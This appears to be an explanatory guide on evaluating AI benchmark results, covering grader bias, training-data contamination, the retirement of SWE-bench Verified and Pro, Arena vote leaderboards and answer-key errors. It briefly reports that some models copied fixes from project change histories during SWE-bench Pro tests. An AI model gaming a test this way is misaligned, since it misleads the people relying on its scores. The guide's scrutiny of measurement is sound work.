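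Running a grader again does not expose its biases. Two of the graders that Norman and colleagues tested gave nearly identical verdicts on every run while clearly favouring answers in one position. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger graders in their study, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helped little, because graders tended to repeat their mistakes. One small grader was right 46.3% of the time with a single vote and 48.2% with five.

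In *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 99 industrial maintenance tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and human experts rated the quality of 30 of the benchmark's own tasks. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.61, against 0.74 to 0.82 among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also works for rating scales. Patel and colleagues cite these figures as a sign that the model is a weaker rater than the people it stands in for. But the raters were not grading models' answers, so the comparison counts less heavily against model graders than it seems to.

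| What they rated | Claude with the experts' consensus | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|
| Realism of the task | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Suitability of its difficulty | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Correctness of the reference answer | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The last row is the closest to grading and has the smallest gap. The study used 30 tasks and one model. It gives a reason not to let a model judge how realistic or difficult specialist work is, but it is weak evidence about how well a model marks answers to that work. For answers that can be checked against a reference, Hua and colleagues found that the model's verdicts closely matched the majority verdicts of human annotators.

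### What to ask for and what to rerun

A buyer should first ask for the full configuration behind a score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that testers record the model version, the company serving it, the prompts, the reasoning effort, the sampling settings, the scoring rules and the code version. For agents, they should also record the tools and agent software. The serving company matters because the same model can have different capabilities when different companies serve it. The guidance builds on a voluntary draft from NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which is also meant to inform people who buy AI systems.

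The buyer should also ask how the tester chose the prompt. If the tester tries ten prompts and reports the best score on the same questions, that score tends to be too high because the prompt was selected partly by luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another.

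The buyer should next rerun the test in several setups it could defend, starting with the one planned for real use. The advice service would test written answers at the reasoning effort it can afford, with two or three versions of the instructions. It should report the score in each setup and the range from lowest to highest. Adding odder setups can widen this range but never narrow it, so it should not be read as a margin of error. The service should also count the setups in which each model leads and read some of the failed answers. If many of those are correct but in the wrong format, it should fix the harness before comparing models.

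Finally, people should grade a sample of the answers by hand without knowing which model wrote them. In the invented comparison of 500 questions, Model A was right and Model B wrong on 28 items, and the reverse was true on 20. If a model had graded those answers, the staff could first check the 48 items on which the results differed, then take a random sample of the other 452 to look for mistakes the grader made on both models. If they found that Model A's answer was wrong on nine of its 28 items, those nine mistakes among 1,000 graded answers would be enough to put Model B ahead.

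## Checking whether the questions were in the training data

If a model's training data contained a benchmark's questions or answers, a correct answer may come from memory, and the score no longer indicates how the model would do on new questions. This problem is called contamination, and careful grading cannot detect it. Training on the subject itself is not contamination. Official guidance on rent teaches a model what the advice service needs it to know, while the service's 500 test questions and their answers give it an advantage that disappears when callers ask something else.

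### How test questions get into training data

Developers take much of their training text from the web, where anyone can download most static benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) describes several ways benchmark questions can get into training data. A web crawler can copy the benchmark's own files, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the questions. In the later stages of training, developers may also add practice questions that resemble the benchmark. Some may deliberately include test questions to raise a score.

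Developers who try to remove test questions from training data can still miss them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3. One dataset from the later stages of training contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported scores. The developers have since fixed the error.

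The researchers also looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same task as a test item in different words, or supply the idea needed to solve it. They searched all the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the earlier data for passages close in meaning to each test item, then had a Gemini model judge the closest matches. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competition programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python. The MBPP result is less alarming than it looks, because training on a duplicate of a basic exercise is hard to distinguish from learning to program. One MBPP task, for example, is to flatten a nested list, which many programming courses teach.

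### Why the score rises

In the simplest case, a model has seen a share α of the items, and

score = (1 − α) × accuracy on unseen items + α × accuracy on seen items

As an invented example, suppose a model correctly answers 75% of questions it hasn't seen and 95% of those it has. If one in five test questions leaked into its training data, it will score 79% on the test but still answer only 75% of callers' new questions correctly.

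*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how contamination affected the scores of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks. The copies made no difference to the score on one of the six.

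A model's score also depends on how many copies of the test were in its training data. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data with between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and the larger of these models gained more from the same number of copies.

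The formula above assumes that only the leaked items get easier, but the benefit can spread. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and then tested it on both halves:

| Benchmark | Training material | Gain on the half it saw | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, reasoning about stories | Exact or semantic duplicates | about 20 points | about 20 points |
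| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 2 points | 7 points |

Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, so the model seems to have become better at the particular test. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. Their evidence is uneven, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark paired with MuSR, and the benchmark paired with the logic puzzles consists of science questions.

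They also estimated that about four training examples in 10,000 are semantic duplicates, and found that duplicates at that rate raised scores on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points. But they found none of MuSR in Olmo 3's data and had to write those duplicates themselves, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether Olmo 3's published MuSR score was too high.

### Looking for leaked questions

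Developers usually search their training data for text that overlaps with the test. The filter for GPT-3 looked for matches of 13 words in a row, and the one for GPT-4 looked for matches of 50 characters. Such filters catch copies but miss most rewording. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.6%.

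Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions instead. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained both the correct answer and a substantial part of the question's wording. A developer could have collected those questions, but the search cannot show whether any model trained on them.

Another method hides part of a test question and asks the model to complete it. Reddy and Karmakar masked one wrong option, told six models which option was correct, and asked for the missing text. A model that has never seen the question has little basis for producing the exact words of a wrong answer, yet on average the models did so 14.2% of the time. The study's headline figure of 72.5% also counts partial matches and correct guesses of a single word missing from the question. Both are much weaker evidence that a model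 has seen the question, since it can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The study used random guessing as its baseline, but a fair baseline would be the same models' success on questions written after their training. The method can also miss a model that trained on paraphrases and knows the answer but not the original wording.

A tester can also reword the questions and see whether accuracy falls. On 100 MMLU questions, Reddy and Karmakar found that average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% after paraphrasing, and to 54.5% when the new wording described people and things instead of naming them. They report a 7.0-point drop from the original questions to the indirect descriptions, but the drop is 11.5 points in their breakdown by subject. Indirect descriptions could also make a question harder for a model that had never seen it. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases,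 scored 8.9 points higher on them than on the originals.

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked whether damaging test questions raised models' scores, when it should lower them. They deleted parts of 100 questions, reworded what remained and added irrelevant text, then gave models one or more damaged versions of each question. Several models did better than they had with a full restatement of the question, which Song and colleagues interpret as a sign that the fragments triggered recall of memorized test material. But several damaged versions together can supply what each one is missing, and with only 100 questions, some conditions will beat the baseline by chance.

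A tester who can see the probabilities a model gives to each word can use statistical methods to check whether the benchmark's text is suspiciously predictable to the model. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. The most successful method compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has certainly not seen. It still wrongly flagged three OLMo 2 models as having trained on parts of MMLU and DROP, probably because the two sets of questions differed in style or difficulty.

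A finding of "no evidence of contamination" may only mean that the check was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of leaked items that a check has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items and e is the gap between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen items. With 500 items and an e of 0.5, about 22% of the test items would need to have leaked for the check to be dependable. This figure is only a rough guide because the formula was unreliable in the paper's trials with small samples.

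The most direct check is a parallel test, made of new questions written to the same specification. New questions may happen to be harder, so the tester also needs a model known to be clean:

inflation ≈ (suspect model's old score − its new score) − (clean model's old score − its new score)

In an invented example, Model A falls from 79% to 71% on the new questions, while a clean model falls from 70% to 67%. Model A's score fell by five points more, which is the estimated inflation. With 500 questions in each test, Wang's rule of thumb for the error of a lead gives this estimate a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it falls just short of the 95% standard. A parallel test can also miss shallow generalization, because a model that has practised on similar questions will do well on the new ones too. Detecting this requires a different kind of test of the same ability.

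### Whether the ranking survives

If contamination raises every model's score by about the same amount, the order stays the same. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) supports this with results for 47 public models on four benchmarks. The rank correlation between the original leaderboard and one based on paraphrased items was 0.997. With newly generated items it was 0.972, and the study attributes the difference to the extra chance variation from using a new set of items.

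Even with correlations this high, models can change rank. If these are Spearman correlations, the usual kind, 0.997 among 47 models means that models typically move about one place, and 0.972 means about three. Such shifts hardly matter to a manager cutting forty models to five, but they could change which model comes first. Paraphrasing the questions also cannot remove an advantage that a model gained by training on paraphrases.

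Testing every model on both the old items and new ones written by people would provide stronger evidence. If the old and new rankings agreed as closely as rankings from two sets of new items, contamination would not have detectably changed the order. The comparison should report changes among the top models separately, because a wide spread of ability keeps the overall correlation high. It should also include models with different amounts of contamination, because a developer that trained on the test while its rivals did not could gain about ten points, as in the Qwen experiment, and pass many competitors.

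Having the questions in the training data can inflate models' scores even if it doesn't change their ranking. If the advice service will only use a model that answers at least 90% of questions correctly, it needs to know whether a published 92% is really 85%.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a repaired version of SWE-bench. The original took problems that developers had already fixed in open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. Some of those tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500.

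On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

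It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task did not require. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single problem, while its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
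- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found faults in 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no legitimate solution could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

Leaked solutions could help a model pass even faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and in its written reasoning the model identified from memory roughly which software version had introduced it.

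OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. Because GPT-5 had the descriptions, solutions and tests, a second model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

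These examples show that solutions had leaked to models from three companies. OpenAI published neither the number of affected tasks nor an estimate of the effect, so the examples don't show how much the leaks raised any score. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may also have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since contamination can make its rivals' models look better than they are. But the audit also found leaked solutions in OpenAI's own model.

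OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and milder leaks there. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

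If 30% of a test's tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The model may have memorized the answers, but some of the tasks also accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories during the test. Searching the training data would not reveal this kind of leak. OpenAI did not name a replacement, but called for new benchmarks written for the purpose by experienced developers.

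### Keeping the questions secret or new

Benchmark designers can keep their questions private, replace them regularly or hide them from the developer during the test. Keeping questions secret is hard because a tester normally sends them to the developer's own computers. The developer could instead give the tester the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

| Arrangement | Can the developer see the questions? | Can the tester see the weights? | Can the public inspect the questions? |
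|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Yes | Only if the developer releases them | Yes |
| Private test on the developer's computers | Yes, once the test runs | No | No |
| Private test on the tester's computers | No | Yes | No |
| Double-blind test | No | No | No |

**Private tests.** According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the safety benchmark AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. Developers can see what kind of prompt to expect without seeing the official test. But outsiders cannot check the private prompts for faulty items the way OpenAI's reviewers did with SWE-bench. The problem is worse when a developer owns the private test. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE benchmark, on which the company reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published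 no results for other companies' models and no description of the tasks.

Some benchmarks regularly replace their questions so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their publication dates, so a tester can use only those published after a model's knowledge cutoff. LiveBench applies the same idea to several subjects. Designers can publish the old questions when they retire them, which makes these tests more open than private ones, and replacing questions also helps when the facts have changed. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that such benchmarks need continuous maintenance. Scores from different dates are also harder to compare. If last spring's best model scored 70% and this autumn's scores 75%, the new questions may be easier, and the operator has to run the old model on them to find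 out. A new programming problem can also have the same solution as an old one that the model saw in training.

**Double-blind tests.** On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a Google DeepMind trial with one of the company's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one test, using AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts. Both used a secure enclave, computer hardware that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

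1. One side starts the enclave, which produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. Google sends in the model, and the tester sends in the prompts, both encrypted.
4. Both sides approve the code, and the enclave runs the model on the prompts.
5. The tester receives the results, and the enclave shuts down.

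AVERI's staff could read the prompts and graded the model's answers, but they could not see the weights. Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

The tester still had to trust Google to some extent. An enclave's protection holds unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it, and Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google's services also verified the fingerprint, and AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the last two limits and say the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review, since encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. Their paper gives no scores. A leaderboard produced this way would need every developer to take part, and the public still could not inspect the questions.

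### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Developers already know that some scores are doubtful. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro with a note about memorization, and that Anthropic disclosed that its checks had flagged some problems in three SWE-bench tests. Both companies published the scores anyway. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", a record published alongside the score that covers

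- how people reviewed the items and which ones they removed,
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the tasks do not state,
- what the operator did to prevent and detect leaks,
- how much uncertainty remains, and
- a second score on the cleaner items, where some are cleaner than others.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. Both of OpenAI's audits fall short of that standard because the company published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task. Publishing every verdict on a private test could reveal the questions, but the operator could still release the totals and let an independent reviewer see the rest.

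The advice service could keep such a record for its own 500 questions. It should note which companies have received each question, because testing a model through a company's online service reveals the questions to that company. Holding back some questions to guard against the winner's curse also keeps them from every company until the service has chosen a model.

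## Reading leaderboards built from users' votes

A leaderboard built from votes has no reference answers to leak. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the best-known one in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Its users ask their own questions, many of them new, and judge the answers.

### From votes to ratings

After reading replies from two unnamed models, the user votes for one or declares a tie. The Bradley–Terry model treats each language model as having a single strength and assumes that the gap between two strengths determines how often each model wins. On Arena's scale,

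P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) ÷ 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The software looks for the set of ratings that makes the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding 100 points to every rating would change nothing.

The text leaderboard that Arena published on 22 November 2026 ranked 427 models using about 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, the second model had 1,520 and the tenth had 1,501. If ties count as half a win, the 26-point gap between first and tenth means that voters would prefer the leader about 54 times in 100, since 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−26/400)) is about 0.54. They would prefer the leader to the second model about 51 times in 100. A gap of 100 points corresponds to 64 wins in 100, and a gap of 400 points to 91.

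The formula also ranks models that users have never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. That prediction can be wrong if users compared A and B mostly on coding questions but B and C mostly on poems.

### What a vote rewards

Voters often cannot check the facts in an answer. In an invented example, Model A gives this year's benefit rates in two plain sentences, while Model B gives last year's rates in a longer, neatly formatted answer. 10% of voters know the current rates and always pick A. The other 90% can't tell which rates are current, and 60% of them prefer the longer answer. Model B then wins 54% of the votes (0.9 × 60%), which corresponds to a lead of about 28 points, slightly more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena.

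Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer had made up a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Two people picking answers at random would disagree half the time, so the result suggests that the votes had little to do with what Surge AI's reviewers valued. It does not mean that 52% of the winning answers were wrong. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable.

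Length and layout are easier to judge than facts. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard, measured their influence in *Does style matter?* (2024). It added style to the Bradley–Terry calculation, in effect giving length a rating of its own:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × z

Here z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, then rescaled, and γ is the weight that voters appear to give it. Because of the division, a gap of 20 words counts as small between answers of 520 and 500 words (0.02 before rescaling) but large between answers of 40 and 20 words (0.33). LMSYS did the same for headings, bold text and lists, and estimated all the weights together with the models' strengths. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, which was about eight times the next largest, that of lists.

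| Model (August 2024) | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

The correction for style may remove some credit that a model deserves. As LMSYS acknowledges, an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the calculation cannot separate the two effects. In August 2025 Arena turned the correction off by default on its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes differently there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026 it used the same technique to correct votes from a new source for a tendency to favour the answer on the left.

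None of this corrects for factual errors. If two answers have the same length and layout but one is out of date, voters who can't tell which one is outdated will still split about evenly.

### Publishing the best of several versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The researchers found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, saw the ratings privately and published only the rating they chose. Of the versions tested this way between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

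This practice raises ratings even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten equal versions, each of which would win half its comparisons in the long run. After 1,000 votes, a version's win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, which is worth about 11 rating points. The highest of ten such results lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the published rating will be about 17 points too high. It is the winner's curse, at work before the public sees any score. The same calculation for other cases, ignoring ties and any error in the opponents' ratings, gives:

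| Equal versions tested (invented example) | Average excess, 1,000 votes each | Average excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from that noise.

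The two sides disagree much more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulation is hard to use as evidence because their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while their main text gives about 50 points from twenty. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ability among the versions, and estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The invented calculation gives 14 points for that case, which supports Arena's estimate. But 11 points is more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026, and the benefit is larger when each version has fewer votes.

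New votes reduce the excess. If the best of ten versions starts 17 points too high after 1,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, its combined rating will be about 6 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, and Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best one. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Any part of that gap due to a real difference in what voters like will remain after new votes.

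Private selection can also distort static benchmarks, but less so when the versions are similar, because they tend to miss the same questions and their scores differ less by chance. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being convincing. In their scenarios, a developer who had tried 27 similar versions would need the same lead as one who had tried between 5 and 19 independent ones. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the third-placed model's lead over the next one stopped being convincing if its developer had tried just three versions. Similarity gives less protection on Arena because each version gets different questions from different people, which is how two identical copies ended up 17 points apart.

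### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of its Maverick model on the leaderboard was not the one that people could download. In a response quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the version they ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

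*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) ranked 52 models from Arena votes, including both versions. The customized version came ninth, and the downloadable one was outside the top 15. A buyer who relied on the customized version's rating would have got a model that voters liked much less. The advice service should therefore check that the exact name and settings on a leaderboard match what it can buy.

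### Who gets the votes and the questions

A developer that runs its own model on Arena sees every question users put to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data from Arena's comparisons and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The two figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%.

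Past Arena prompts are useful to developers because users submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To measure how much Arena data might help, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons when the mixture contained no Arena data and 49.9% when it contained 70%. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain was specific to Arena-style questions. Arena pointed out that a language model had judged these comparisons, so the experiment does not establish how much human votes would have changed.

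The study also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retired models keep their old votes while the questions change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking.

### What the operators changed

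LMSYS (2024) had already published rules for private testing when Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed policy. The rules, published in March 2024, let developers test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results in private. But the rules describe testing one model, and Arena promised in its reply to Singh and colleagues to state explicitly that developers could test several.

Arena has since changed several of its methods:

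- In July 2025 it improved the weighting that keeps frequently shown models from counting too heavily in the ratings. It also strengthened its limits on repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes.
- In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive.
- By April 2026, a developer that wanted a rating published before a model's full release had to confirm in writing that the two versions were identical. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) provides for removing the model if they turn out to differ.

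Retired models now appear on a public list, but the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, suggesting three at a time. Without those changes, readers cannot tell how many versions a developer tried, so they should not give weight to a small lead until the preliminary label disappears.

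### One ranking for many languages

Even a rating free of private selection averages the votes of people who want different things. Moondra and colleagues studied about 89,000 Arena votes with a clear winner, in 116 languages. They calculated separate Bradley–Terry ratings for each language, language family, type of task and combination of these, leaving out groups with fewer than 50 votes. Grok 4 came third overall but last of the 52 models among users of Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. Rankings by task alone predicted votes about as poorly as the overall ranking, but rankings that took language into account fitted their own groups' votes much better.

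Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. About seven in ten votes cancelled out, because each vote for one model over another was matched by an opposite vote. Moondra and colleagues take this as a sign of groups with conflicting tastes, but it would also happen if everyone had the same tastes and the better-liked model in each pair won 65% of the time. The rankings for small groups are also unreliable. Fifty votes are too few even to connect 52 models through comparisons, and the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to calculate it.

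One proposal is to replace the overall ranking with a small set of rankings. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the model that won the vote at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65%. The simplest method picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most remaining votes, and so on. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%.

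That comparison makes the set look better than it is, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings, chosen after the vote is known, agrees with it. Two rankings in opposite orders, with wide gaps between the models, would cover every vote but give a buyer no guidance. One published set consists of rankings for Thai, creative requests in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, coding in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian, and an English-speaking buyer would not know which to consult. A better test would assign each user a ranking in advance, based on language and task, and check it against new votes.

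It is still good advice to look at the relevant group, provided that the group is large. Since November 2025 Arena has published rankings for eight occupational fields, including one for legal and government questions that is closer to the advice service's work than the overall list. A model's lead in one field can differ from its overall lead. In the software ranking of 22 November 2026, which used about three million votes, Gemini 4 Carbon was one point ahead of the next model, compared with seven points overall.

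### Where votes are the right measure

Votes work best when the user is the right person to judge the answer. Someone who asks for a politer version of a letter knows which of two drafts they would rather send, and comparing the drafts with a reference answer would be no better a test. Users are also the right judges of tone and of whether an explanation was easy to follow. Arena collects more of these judgments than any panel of reviewers could, and they come from the people who wrote the requests.

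The advice service could use votes in the same way once two models have passed its accuracy test. It could show callers an answer from each model, with the names hidden and the order shuffled, and ask which is clearer. Advisers would check the facts separately. If callers prefer one model 60% of the time, about 200 votes from different callers would give the service an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

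## Checking the answer key for wrong and outdated answers

A benchmark's answer key is its full list of reference answers, and a mistake in it can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Some reference answers were wrong from the start, and others became outdated when the facts changed. Reviewers find original mistakes by solving the questions again, and outdated answers by looking up what has changed since.

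### Why key errors matter most near 100%

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's items have wrong reference answers. A model answers a share a of the sound items correctly, and on the faulty items it happens to give the key's wrong answer a share m of the time. Then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

If e is 5% and m is zero, even a perfect model scores only 95%. This hardly affects the reading of a weak model's score, because most of its failures are its own. With a strong model, most of the apparent failures come from the key:

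| Accuracy on sound items (invented example, 5% of key wrong) | Score | Share of failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

A model that fails 3% of sound items makes three times as many errors on them as one that fails 1%. On this benchmark, the two models would fail 7.9% and 6.0% of all items, and a buyer would probably think them about equally dependable. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified similarly limited the scores models could reach.

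In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers usually call a benchmark saturated once the best scores reach 90% to 95%, blame the remaining failures on errors in the answer key, and move on to harder questions. As a result, nobody finds out whether the best models can do the easy tasks every time.

### Answers that were never right

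Vendrow and colleagues checked questions from fifteen older benchmarks for errors. They put each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every one that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They dropped questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, and corrected the reference answer where only that was wrong. They call the cleaned sets platinum benchmarks. One faulty question mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer in the key is 2. Another mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end.

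Reviewers who checked a sample of 300 GSM8K questions dropped 26 and corrected the answer to one, a fault rate of 9%. They dropped or corrected 90 of 250 questions in SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, largely because the questions allowed more answers than anyone could list. Two of the three logic tests, which software had generated, had no faults.

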